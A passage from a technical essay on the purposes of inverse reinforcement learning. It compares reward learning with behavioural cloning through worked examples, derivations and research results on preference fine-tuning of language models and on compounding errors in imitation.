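# Why learn a reward function at all? The purposes of inverse reinforcement learning

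## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and what is the alternative?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what someone is trying to achieve from a record of their behaviour. Researchers call whoever is observed the "expert", whether it is a driver, a foraging animal or a computer program, and whether or not it behaves well. The methods produce a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, or to each situation and action. These numbers are chosen so that the observed behaviour is the best, or nearly the best, way to collect high numbers over time. IRL is so named because it reverses reinforcement learning, in which a programmer supplies the reward function and the machine finds, by trial and error, a way of acting that earns a lot of reward.

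Economists and cognitive scientists often want the reward function itself. Most machine learning users want a machine that acts as the expert does, and behavioural cloning is a more direct way to get one. The programmer uses the record of the expert's behaviour to train a model to output the action the expert took in each situation, without using a reward function. It is not obvious why anyone would infer a reward function first, and the reasons people give differ considerably.

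### The decision problem

Researchers on both sides describe the expert's situation as a Markov decision process. Each state $s$ in this process contains everything about the present that affects what happens next. In each state, the agent picks an action $a$. The dynamics $p(s' \mid s,a)$ are the probabilities that this action leads to each possible next state $s'$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The reward function $r(s,a)$ assigns a number to each step. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, so that a reward $t$ steps away has weight $\gamma^t$.

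A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the discounted reward an agent can expect from following it:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

An optimal policy has the highest value attainable from every state. That highest value obeys the Bellman equation, which breaks a long problem into single steps: the value of a state is the best available sum of reward now and discounted value later,

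$$V(s) = \max_{a}\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big].$$

The bracketed quantity, usually called $Q(s,a)$, is the value of taking action $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards. Given the states, actions, dynamics, discount and reward, a planning program can solve this equation for the policy. A reinforcement learning program can learn the policy without knowing the dynamics, by trying actions and observing the results. In the inverse problem, the reward is unknown, and we are instead given a set of demonstrations, each a recorded sequence of the expert's states and actions.

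Suppose an agent stands in a hallway with two doors. The left door leads to the kitchen and the right door to the library, and the episode ends when the agent enters either room. There are three states and two actions, the dynamics are deterministic, and the discount factor can be 1 because the agent makes only one choice. Over a hundred evenings, an observer sees the expert take the left door eighty times and the right door twenty times.

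### From demonstrations to a policy, directly or by way of a reward

Behavioural cloning is ordinary supervised learning. The programmer picks a class of policies, often neural networks, and searches it for the one that makes the recorded actions most probable:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{i} \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i),$$

where the sum runs over every state and action in the demonstrations. In the hallway the answer is "left with probability 0.8". The calculation uses no dynamics, and the learner never has to act while it trains. When the demonstrations are texts and the policy is a language model, the same procedure has the name supervised fine-tuning.

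An IRL method applied to the same hundred evenings instead returns a reward function that specifies how much more the kitchen is worth than the library. To turn that reward into a policy, a planner or reinforcement learning program needs either the dynamics or an environment to practise in. In this hallway, the resulting policy is again "left with probability 0.8", so the extra step gives no benefit.

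The difference between learning a policy and learning a reward function matters in bigger problems. *Imitation Learning*, a chapter of Stanford lecture notes on robot autonomy, gives the example of a car that must cross a city quickly after watching an expert do it. A cloned policy is essentially a memory of turns, such as a right turn at a certain junction, and doesn't help at junctions the expert never visited. A learner that infers rewards might instead find that the expert's routes have few stop signs and high speed limits, and look for other routes with the same qualities. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) describe the contrast as how an expert solves a task versus why the expert behaves that way.

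A common motive for IRL is that reward functions are hard to write by hand. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving, which involves trading off following distance, speed, lane changes, the nearness of pedestrians and much else. Both men could drive, but neither believed he could write down the weights. In practice, engineers adjust a handwritten reward until the behaviour looks right. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same difficulty for a task as simple as putting a peg in a hole from camera images. This is a good reason not to write the reward by hand, but it doesn't settle the choice between IRL and cloning the behaviour, because cloning doesn't require a handwritten reward either.

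### The loop

Nearly all IRL methods have the same skeleton.

1. Propose a reward function $r_\theta$, where $\theta$ is a list of adjustable numbers. The first proposal can be arbitrary.
2. Work out the behaviour this reward implies, by planning or by reinforcement learning. The result is a policy, together with a tally of the states and actions that an agent following it would meet.
3. Compare the tally with the demonstrations.
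4. Adjust $\theta$ so that whatever the expert does more often than the learner earns more, and whatever the expert does less often earns less. Return to step 2, and stop when the difference is small.

Applying the loop to the hallway example requires an assumption about how the expert chooses. A strictly optimal agent who prefers the kitchen would go there every evening, so the twenty visits to the library would rule out that preference. Many methods therefore assume the expert is soft-optimal, meaning that the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. Better actions are then more likely but not certain. If the kitchen is worth $\theta_K$ and the library $\theta_L$, the probability of going left, to the kitchen, is $e^{\theta_K}/(e^{\theta_K}+e^{\theta_L})$.

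The learner starts with both rooms worth 0. The implied policy goes left half the time, against the expert's 0.8. Its probability of reaching the kitchen is 0.3 too low and its probability of reaching the library is 0.3 too high, so the learner raises $\theta_K$ to 0.3 and lowers $\theta_L$ to −0.3. The policy then goes left with probability 0.65. The gap is now about 0.15, and moving the two numbers by that much again brings the probability to 0.71. The steps get smaller, and the process settles where the kitchen is worth 1.39 more than the library (the natural logarithm of 4, since the expert went left four times as often as right). Only this difference affects the fit, so adding ten to both rooms would fit the hundred evenings just as well. In larger problems, too, many different rewards fit the same behaviour.

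With one choice, step 2 is a line of arithmetic, but in a real problem it means solving a whole reinforcement learning problem on every pass through the loop. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, call this the inner loop and the adjustment of the reward the outer loop. They find it odd to handle a fairly easy problem, imitation, by repeatedly solving a hard one. They prove that in the worst case the standard algorithms need a number of interactions with the environment that grows exponentially with the length of the task, on the order of $|\mathcal{A}|^{T}$ for $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions and $T$ steps, because the learner may have to search everywhere for the reward. They instead start practice runs from states the expert visited in the demonstrations. This reduces the number of interactions needed per pass to a polynomial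 in $T$, though it can weaken the guarantee on how well the final policy performs.

### Three standard forms

What to compare in step 3, and how to model choice in step 2, remain open in this outline. Abbeel and Ng's answer was to compare features. They assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, $r(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ might record whether the car has just hit something or is in the middle lane. The value of a policy is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where

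$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\phi(s_t)\right]$$

is the policy's feature expectation, the discounted amount of each feature that an agent following it collects. If a learner's feature expectations lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's, then for every weight vector of length at most 1 the learner's value lies within $\epsilon$ of the expert's. So the learner does about as well as the expert on the expert's own reward without anyone finding out which reward that is.

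Abbeel and Ng's algorithm keeps a list of policies. On each pass, it finds the weights under which the expert beats every listed policy by the widest margin, then adds the best policy for those weights to the list. It stops when no weights give the expert a margin above $\epsilon$, at which point some mixture of the listed policies matches the expert to within $\epsilon$. They proved that it stops after a bounded number of passes. If the true reward is only approximately a weighted sum of the chosen features, the loss in performance grows only in proportion to the largest approximation error.

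In the hallway example, suppose the features are "in the kitchen" and "in the library", and the expert's expectations for them are 0.8 and 0.2. If the first policy on the list always goes right, the expert beats it under weights that favour the kitchen, and the best policy for those weights always goes left. Once both policies are on the list, no weights let the expert beat both, so the algorithm stops. Choosing "always left" with probability 0.8 and "always right" otherwise at the start of each evening reproduces the expert's habits exactly. But the final weights are equal for the two rooms, so the learned reward does not distinguish the kitchen from the library. Abbeel and Ng acknowledged that their guarantee rests on matching features, and they did not promise to recover the reward.

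Many policies, or mixtures of policies, can share the same feature expectations, and feature matching gives no reason to prefer one of them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, broke the tie with a principle from statistics. Among all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the expert's features, take the one with the highest entropy, which is to say the one that commits itself to least beyond the data. When chance plays no part in the dynamics, the solution has a simple form: the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ is proportional to the exponential of its total reward,

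$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_t \theta \cdot \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

The weights $\theta$ enter the derivation as Lagrange multipliers that enforce the match on each feature, and they also serve as the weights of a reward. The rule for adjusting them is the one from the hallway example: subtract the learner's total for each feature from the expert's, and add a fraction of the difference to that feature's weight. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is also the rule for maximum likelihood. Searching for the least committed policy that matches the features therefore leads to the same solution as searching for the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable under soft-optimal choice.

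Where the dynamics do involve chance, the 2008 version has a flaw. It counts the randomness of the world as part of the entropy to maximise, and so favours actions with uncertain outcomes. Ziebart and two of the same colleagues corrected this in 2010 by counting only the randomness in the agent's own choices, the causal entropy. In the corrected method the maximum in the Bellman equation gives way to a smooth substitute:

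$$V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad Q(s,a) = r_\theta(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s' \mid s,a)V(s'), \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}.$$

Step 2 of the loop becomes a backward pass that solves these equations and then a forward pass that counts how often the resulting policy encounters each feature.

Researchers disagree about what the exponential stands for. Gleave and Toyer treat the less likely actions as random mistakes, so the expert choosing between the two doors went into the library by mistake twenty times. Economists who use the same formula assume the expert chose correctly every evening, for reasons the observer could not see, such as hunger or a half-read book. The choices observed over the hundred evenings are the same under both interpretations.

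Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), of 2016, needs no hand-picked features. They compared how often expert and learner take each action in each state, and gave the comparison to a second neural network, the discriminator. Its output $D(s,a)$ is an estimate of the probability that a given state and action came from the expert. As Rawat and Rust write the objective, it is

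$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{D}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[\log D(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)\big] - \lambda H(\pi),$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, $H$ is the causal entropy and $\lambda$ its weight. The inner maximisation trains the discriminator to separate the two sources. The outer minimisation trains the policy, by reinforcement learning, to go where $D$ is high. Training alternates between the two, and since the learner only has to act and record the result, nobody needs to know the dynamics.

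In the hallway, a learner who opens each door half the time faces an ideal discriminator with $D = 0.8/(0.8+0.5) \approx 0.62$ for the left door and $0.2/(0.2+0.5) \approx 0.29$ for the right, which pushes the learner left. Once the learner matches the expert, $D$ is one half for both doors, so it no longer pushes the learner left or indicates any preference for the kitchen. Sources differ on whether this method, GAIL, counts as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Swamy and colleagues include it, whereas Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis list it under direct imitation, a separate category from IRL.

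The case for the wider usage is that a single game covers all these methods. Write $J(\pi,f)$ for the total reward that policy $\pi$ collects under reward function $f$. The learner then solves

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{f}\; J(\pi_E,f) - J(\pi,f).$$

One player picks the reward function $f$ under which the expert outscores the learner by the most, and the other picks the learner's policy to close that gap. This is feature matching when $f$ must be a weighted sum of features, and it is close to the adversarial form when $f$ can be a neural network. If a policy leaves no gap under any allowed $f$, it does as well as the expert on the expert's own reward, as long as that reward is one of the allowed functions.

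### Origins

Researchers studied the inverse problem before it was called inverse reinforcement learning. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked which quadratic costs would make a given rule for steering a linear system optimal. Economists came to the question separately. In 1987 John Rust studied Harold Zurcher, who managed a bus fleet in Madison, Wisconsin, and decided each month whether to maintain each bus's engine or buy a new one. Rust estimated the costs that would make Zurcher's decisions sensible. His study became a founding work of structural estimation, in which economists infer preferences to predict how people would respond to changed circumstances. The course notes *Rust (1987) Part 1* give "inverse reinforcement learning model" as another name for Rust's model. Rust and Pranjal Rawat describe maximum causal entropy IRL as mathematically almost identical to the economists'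 models.

Stuart Russell posed the problem to machine learning researchers in 1998. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit him with recognising at the time that even perfect knowledge of optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. Andrew Ng and Russell gave the first algorithms in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). They characterised all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. Because there were inconveniently many, they proposed using a linear program to pick one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. They intended the method for teaching machines skills from demonstrations and for finding out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising.

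People still defend learning a reward first by quoting a sentence from their paper. They wrote that all reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward, rather than the policy, is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the ...". Abbeel and Ng repeated this in 2004, added that the reward is also a better definition than the value function, and concluded that learning the reward "seems natural". Swamy and colleagues quoted it again in 2023.

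"Presupposition" is accurate, because the sentence describes what a field takes for granted, and in that field somebody gives the learner a correct reward at the outset. A reward inferred from a limited set of demonstrations may not have the same virtues. Each adjective is also a separate claim that needs its own test. "Succinct" means that the reward takes less to write down, and perhaps less data to learn, than the policy. "Robust" suggests that behaviour stays good when something goes slightly wrong, and "transferable" that the same reward remains right when the dynamics change. A reward can have one of these virtues and lack another. Suppose the kitchen is behind the left door. A reward of 1 for choosing the left door is as succinct as a reward of 1 for reaching the kitchen, and both make going left the best choice. If someone swaps the rooms behind the doors, only the reward for reaching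 the kitchen still leads the learner there.

People have learned rewards from demonstrations for five purposes. Some expect the reward to be simpler than the policy, and so easier to learn. Some want to keep small errors from compounding, which happens when successive errors lead the learner into states the expert never showed. Roboticists and economists want a reward that still applies when the dynamics change, as with a different robot body or a different tax. Researchers who study human and animal behaviour want to explain why the expert acted. Others hope the learner will outperform the expert by pursuing the same aim more skilfully.

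## Is a reward simpler to learn than a policy?

Ng and Russell make the case for simplicity more cautiously than many who repeat it. Rawat and Rust quote them as writing that the reward "often provides a much more parsimonious description of behavior". *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) omits the "often" and describes a reward function as a succinct form of an agent's preferences. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) describe the reward as often much more succinct than the optimal policy, especially in tasks that involve planning.

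### Counting rewards and policies

Suppose an expert walks to a goal in a maze of 100 cells, choosing one of four directions at each cell. A deterministic policy lists a direction for every cell, so there are $4^{100}$ possible policies, or about $10^{60}$. If the only plausible rewards are "1 for reaching this particular cell, 0 everywhere else", there are 100 possible rewards. Specifying the policy therefore takes 200 bits, while specifying the reward takes fewer than 7.

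A shorter description also means that the learner needs less data. Suppose a learner has to choose among $N$ candidates, one of which is correct. By a standard result in learning theory, about

$$n \approx \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{N}{\delta}$$

independent examples are enough to find, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a candidate that errs on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases. The succinctness argument concerns the size of $N$. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies the learner can represent, $\mathcal{R}$ the set of rewards it treats as plausible, and

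$$\Pi(\mathcal{R}) = \{\pi \in \Pi : \pi \text{ is optimal for some } r \in \mathcal{R}\}.$$

Cloning has to search all of $\Pi$, while IRL only has to search $\Pi(\mathcal{R})$, which contains at most one policy per reward as long as each reward determines a single policy. Soft-optimal choice ensures this, as does a fixed rule for breaking ties. In the maze, this reduces $\ln N$ from about 139 to 4.6.

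Suppose the expert walks through fifteen cells and stops. A cloner gets fifteen directions from this and no data on the other 85 cells. A learner that considers only goal rewards can infer that the goal is where the expert stopped, and a planner can then work out the direction from any other cell. But the planner needs a map of the maze, which cloning doesn't require.

The argument also depends on $\mathcal{R}$ being small. If any reward is allowed, learning a reward first doesn't narrow the search. For any policy $\pi$ that gives every action positive probability, we can set $r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$. In the soft Bellman equations of the previous section, $V$ is then zero everywhere, so $Q = \log \pi$ and the soft-optimal policy is $\pi$. Every such policy is therefore soft-optimal for some reward, so $\Pi(\mathcal{R})$ is as big as $\Pi$.

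Researchers therefore have to impose simplicity themselves, as Abbeel and Ng did by using weighted sums of features. Ng and Russell penalised the total size of the rewards. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, this penalty encourages a reward that is zero in all but a few states, and a heavier penalty gives a simpler reward. The penalty suited one of Ng and Russell's test problems, in which only one state had a reward. For an expert who cares about many things at once, it would produce a reward that is too simple to be correct.

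A policy can be simpler to learn than a reward. Suppose a building has a hundred hallways like the one in the two-door example, each with its own pair of rooms. The expert always takes the left door because the better room is always on the left. The policy is "go left", and a cloner could learn it in a few evenings. A reward defined on rooms has to rank the two rooms in each of the hundred pairs, and a learner that watches the expert in sixty hallways learns nothing about the rooms in the other forty. A programmer could define the reward on actions instead and give 1 for going left, but that reward would only restate the policy.

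### The puzzle in language models

It is harder to see how the argument could apply to language models. Developers often fine-tune these on preferences, which are pairs of answers to the same prompt with a judgement of which is better. They can adjust the policy directly until it favours the better answers over the worse ones by the right amount, usually with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Researchers call this route "offline" because the model generates no answers during training. The "online" route is indirect, like IRL. It first trains a reward model to predict the judgements, then has the policy write new answers and trains it on the reward model's scores.

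The online route usually produces the better model, and *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is strange. The reward model is computed from the pairs, so it can't contain any information about people's preferences that the pairs lack. Having the policy write more text doesn't add any either, since the reward model grades that text. This is an instance of the data processing inequality in information theory. There is also no obvious reason to expect the reward to be simpler than the policy, because developers usually build the reward model from the same network, with a different final layer. The policy can't delete a word it has already written, so another common defence of online training, that it teaches a learner to recover from its mistakes, seems doubtful here.

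They turned the puzzle into a theorem. Under the usual model of preferences, the probability that text $\xi_1$ beats text $\xi_2$ is $\sigma(r(\xi_1)-r(\xi_2))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Every policy defines a reward of this kind, namely the log-probability it gives to the whole text:

$$r_\pi(\xi) = \sum_h \log \pi(a_h \mid s_h).$$

The state $s_h$ is the text so far, and the action $a_h$ is the next token, which is a word or part of one. Offline training amounts to finding the $r_\pi$ that best fits the pairs. If the reward model can represent exactly the functions $r_\pi$ and no others, both routes minimise the same loss over the same set, so they find the same function, $\hat r = \log P_{\hat\pi}$. The online route then computes the soft-optimal policy for $\hat r$, which gives each text a probability proportional to $e^{\hat r(\xi)}$. Since $e^{\hat r(\xi)}$ equals $P_{\hat\pi}(\xi)$,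 this is the same policy that the offline route finds without the extra step.

The result holds for any number of pairs, however they were chosen. It assumes perfect optimisation and leaves out the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model. A companion theorem covers the case with the penalty if the policy class contains the ideal solution.

Swamy and colleagues proved a related result about demonstrations. In self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), a method that Chen and colleagues published in 2024, the model treats each human-written text as the winner of a comparison and its own attempt as the loser. This looks like a way to get a comparison, and so a reward, out of demonstrations alone. For a version of SPIN with a linear loss, the expected update is exactly that of supervised fine-tuning. The model's own samples contribute an extra term,

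$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log P_{\pi_\theta}(\xi)\big] = \nabla_\theta \sum_\xi P_{\pi_\theta}(\xi) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0,$$

which vanishes because probabilities always sum to one. This theorem needs no assumption about what the policy or reward model can represent.

### What the summarisation experiments found

If the two routes are equivalent in theory, at least one of the theory's assumptions must fail in practice. Swamy and colleagues looked for the failure using Pythia, a family of openly available language models, at sizes of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The models had to summarise forum posts in at most 53 tokens, and the training data included about 93,000 prompts with human preferences.

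They made the two routes as alike as they could. The policies and reward models started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same preferences. For the online route, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. They trained on these pairs with DPO, the same algorithm and settings as in the offline route, so that only the pairs differed. GPT-4o judged the results on 600 test posts.

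Online training had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher than offline training, and the gap stayed about the same with smaller fractions of the training data. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, even though it added no new human judgements. The advantage remained when the mathematical objective that both routes are meant to optimise replaced GPT-4o's verdict as the measure.

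Swamy and colleagues argue against one existing explanation for the gap between the two routes, that a model benefits from feedback on its own text in particular. The grades come from a reward model trained on the old pairs, and in principle one could compute the best policy for that reward model without sampling anything. Another existing explanation, that offline methods fail to keep the policy close to the original model, may account for some of the gap, but here the gap remained when both routes used the same regulariser.

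One possible explanation is that redundant examples make the search easier, even when the data already determine a single solution. To test this, they added prompts from another dataset, which nearly tripled the number of online pairs but barely changed the win rate. Another possible explanation is that reward models make better use of varied data than policies do. To test that, they built a narrow dataset in which one model wrote all the summaries and GPT-4o picked the winners, and online training still improved on the offline policy.

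Other researchers had suggested that reward models work better than rewards of the form $r_\pi$ on unfamiliar text. Swamy and colleagues found that they did, but that they were also better on familiar text. Reward models that score whole texts predicted held-out preferences more accurately than $r_\pi$ rewards, which have to split the score across tokens. The more accurate a reward model was on familiar text, the better it was at picking the best of many new summaries. It is still unclear why two networks with the same starting point and the same data should differ even on familiar text.

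Their own explanation is the "generation-verification gap": for many problems, checking an answer is easier than producing one. Anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 is 8,633, but finding those factors from 8,633 alone takes longer. A reward model has to check answers, while a policy has to produce them. Even a very large network tends to settle on a simple function if one fits, so if a good summary is easier to recognise than to write, training will find a simple reward from relatively few pairs. The second stage then only has to consider policies that are soft-optimal for simple rewards. This is Ng and Russell's argument again, except that the small set $\mathcal{R}$ now comes from the way networks learn rather than from a programmer's choice.

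The equivalence theorem seems to stand in the way, because it matches every reward with a policy. But the matching is much harder to compute in one direction. Under a reward $r$ for whole texts, the value of writing token $a$ after the text $s$ is

$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{\xi \text{ continuing } (s,a)} e^{r(\xi)},$$

a sum over every possible way to finish. To get from $r$ to $Q$, one has to solve a reinforcement learning problem. To get from $Q$ to the policy, one only has to take exponentials and normalise. DPO fits $r_\pi$, which behaves like $Q$ and is as complicated as the policy. In principle one could get the same benefit offline by searching only the policies that are soft-optimal for simple rewards, and Swamy and colleagues prove that this would give the same answer when the classes contain the right functions. They know of no way to impose that restriction except by learning the reward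 first.

If they are right, the advantage should disappear when the reward is no simpler than the policy. They tested this first with two-word summaries, which leave almost nothing to plan, and online training gained about 1 point at most. In a second test, they scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words match a human-written reference summary in the same order. To compute this score, a model would have to learn the reference summary for every post, and it could then simply output that summary. Online training brought no improvement in this test.

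I find the ROUGE-L test more persuasive because another pass of offline training raised the score slightly, so the policy could still improve.

Two-word summaries may instead shrink the gap because they leave little room for one to be better than another. Indirect evidence also suggests that good summaries are simple to recognise. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. The prediction that the gap should close with unlimited data remains untested. The gap showed no sign of closing over the range of data tested, which the paper attributes to having far too few pairs. The paper claims only that its explanation of the gap has the least evidence against it.

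All these experiments used preferences, whereas IRL starts from demonstrations. Swamy and colleagues remark that nothing in their objective is specific to preferences, and they cite work by others in which learning a reward from demonstrations also beat supervised fine-tuning. But a demonstration doesn't come with a losing text, as a preference pair does, so the learner has to find something to compare the expert's text with. The SPIN theorem suggests that using the model's own text for this can add nothing. A later section covers how well rewards learned from demonstrations have worked in language models.

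### Rewards, values and the need to ask

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, study demonstrations directly and ask what a learner must be able to represent. They compare the expert's policy, the reward, and the expert's value function $Q^{\pi_E}(s,a)$, which is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the expert. The learner aims to earn as much reward as the expert, but doesn't have to act the same way.

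For that aim, the value function can be much simpler than the policy. Suppose the kitchen and the library are equally good, and the expert chooses between them according to the weather, the day of the week and what is in the fridge. A cloner has to model all of this, while the value function gives both choices the same number. Viano and colleagues show that from any finite set of policies that includes an optimal expert, one can build a set of value functions that is no larger and still good enough to learn from. The reverse doesn't hold. In a family of problems they construct, the expert's actions depend on many details that affect neither the rewards nor the dynamics. Any set of policies that covers the whole family has to be exponentially large, while a two-dimensional set of value functions covers it.

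In problems with a single step, a small set of plausible rewards is enough to learn from demonstrations, as Nirmit Joshi and colleagues proved in 2026. Viano and colleagues prove that this fails with as few as two steps. In their construction, the learner knows the true reward but not the dynamics, and it still needs a number of practice runs proportional to $X/\varepsilon$, where $X$ sets the number of states and $\varepsilon$ is how far the learner may fall short of the expert.

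The building with a hundred hallways shows why. Suppose every hallway has one door to a kitchen and one to a library, assigned at random, and the learner knows that the kitchen is better. To find the kitchen in each hallway, the learner has to ask the expert or open a door. The reward takes one line to write down, but the learner still has to find out a hundred facts about the building. The maze avoided this problem only because the planner had a map.

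The value function contains this missing information, since it gives a higher number to whichever door leads to the kitchen. But demonstrations alone are not enough to exploit it. Viano and colleagues construct problems with only two candidate value functions in which any learner working from recorded demonstrations again needs on the order of $X/\varepsilon$ demonstrations. Learners that derive their policy from the candidate value functions, as several existing methods do, can fail even with infinitely many demonstrations. If two actions have equal value and the expert always takes the same one, such a learner mixes the two. It then regularly reaches states that are not in the demonstrations, where it can't tell which candidate is right.

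What rescues the learner is being able to ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches. Viano and colleagues' algorithm, OVI, learns one time step at a time. It runs the policy learned so far, records the states this leads to, and asks the expert for an action in each. It then repeatedly picks the value function under which the expert's actions beat the learner's by the most, and shifts the policy towards actions that this function rates highly. When the policy for that step is finished, it moves on to the next. The number of questions it needs is at most of the order

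$$\frac{H^5\, Q_{\max}^4 \log A\, \log(|\mathcal{Q}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^4},$$

ignoring smaller logarithmic factors, where $H$ is the number of steps, $Q_{\max}$ the largest possible total reward, $A$ the number of actions and $|\mathcal{Q}|$ the number of candidate value functions. The size of the policy class doesn't appear. The price is a steeper dependence on the length of the task than cloning has, and an expert who is available to answer. Standard IRL methods let the learner practise in the environment but not question the expert, so this guarantee doesn't extend to them.

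To test whether the advantage appears in practice, they gave learners networks no larger than the expert's. They used four simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. In each task, the expert was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, and the learners had two layers of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 units. Offline methods received ten demonstrations, and interactive methods had ten rounds in which the expert labelled the learner's own runs. They repeated each experiment with 50 random seeds.

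At full width, behavioural cloning performed well in all four tasks, and so did DAgger, an interactive form of cloning that also asks the expert about states the learner reaches. Both got worse as the network shrank. OVI did best at every size and still performed well with two units per layer. SPOIL, which learns values from demonstrations without asking the expert anything, generally deteriorated faster than OVI. So neither asking the expert nor learning values was enough on its own to match OVI with small networks. The tasks are small, though, and the theorem doesn't cover the simplified version of OVI used in the experiments, which learns one policy for all time steps.

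In another test, on an artificial problem, OVI reached the expert's level of reward much faster than DAgger, but its behaviour remained as different from the expert's as at the start. That is a failure if the goal is to copy the expert's behaviour faithfully.

Swamy and colleagues treat the value function as hard to learn and the reward as easy. They seem to disagree with Viano and colleagues because the two groups mean different value functions. Swamy and colleagues use the soft value function, which determines the probability of every token and so is as complicated as the policy. Viano and colleagues use one that gives only expected reward, and leaves out how the expert chooses between equally good actions. The dynamics also differ, because a language model's next state is always the old text plus one token. The learner therefore knows the dynamics, as if it had the maze's map, and the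 proof that a reward is not enough doesn't apply.

Even then, turning the reward into a policy takes planning. Joshi and colleagues' method can learn from a small set of rewards for whole answers, but it has to search all possible answers for the highest-scoring one, and their number grows exponentially with length. OVI would replace this search with one small update per token, if the network can represent the value of a half-finished answer and an expert model is available to consult. Viano and colleagues leave open whether this works in practice for language models.

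## Does learning a reward stop small errors from compounding?

Behavioural cloning trains a learner on the states the expert visited, but the learner must act in the states its own actions lead to. Suppose a car learns to steer from an expert who always stayed in the middle of the lane. If the car drifts towards the edge, it has no examples of how to steer back, so it is likely to drift further. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the total error from this compounding can grow with the square of the length of the task. Researchers often give this as a reason to use IRL, in which the learner practises in the states it reaches itself.

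### How a small error grows

Suppose a task has $T$ steps and each bad step costs at most 1. Averaged over the steps, the cloned policy has a probability $\varepsilon$ of choosing a different action from the expert in the states the expert visits. The probability that it differs from the expert at least once in an episode is then at most $T\varepsilon$. In the worst case, it differs at the very first step, never recovers, and pays the full cost on all $T$ steps. Its expected extra cost is

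$$T\varepsilon \times T = T^2\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the learner has a 10% chance of losing 100, so it loses 10 on average. If mistakes are spread evenly over the episode, the average loss is about half that, because a late mistake leaves less time for damage, but the loss still grows with the square of $T$.

If the learner has the same error rate of 0.001 in the states it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proved in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Here $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Their proof replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time. Each extra step under the learner's control adds at most $u$ times the probability of a wrong action at that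 step, and summing over the episode gives $uT\varepsilon$. If $u = 1$, the learner loses at most 0.1 on average instead of 10.

The size of $u$ depends on the task. If the expert could steer back to the middle of the lane within a few steps, $u$ is small however long the journey. If one wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, even the expert can't recover, so $u$ can be as large as $T$, and training on the learner's own states then gives no better guarantee than cloning.

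### What a rollout reveals

The IRL loop described earlier takes into account the states the learner itself reaches, because it compares the demonstrations with rollouts, which are runs where the learner follows its own policy. If the car drifts to the edge of the lane, the edge appears in the rollouts but not in the demonstrations, so the program lowers the reward there. Reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that avoids the edge or steers back from it.

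Let $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RL}}$ be the learner's average shortfall per step relative to the expert, under whichever allowed reward makes that shortfall largest. If the true reward is among those allowed, the learner falls short of the expert by at most $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RL}}T$ over $T$ steps. This guarantee holds almost by definition, so the difficulty lies in making $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RL}}$ small. Because $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is measured over complete rollouts, it already includes any compounding.

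Swamy and colleagues give an example of a mistake that cloning overlooks. At each step, the learner can move up, move down or stay put in a grid of three rows. The expert always stays in the middle row, and the true reward is 1 for every step spent in either of the top two rows. Suppose the learner's policy for the second step wrongly moves down with probability $T\varepsilon$, while its policies for all later steps stay in the same row. The learner must still choose a policy for the first step.

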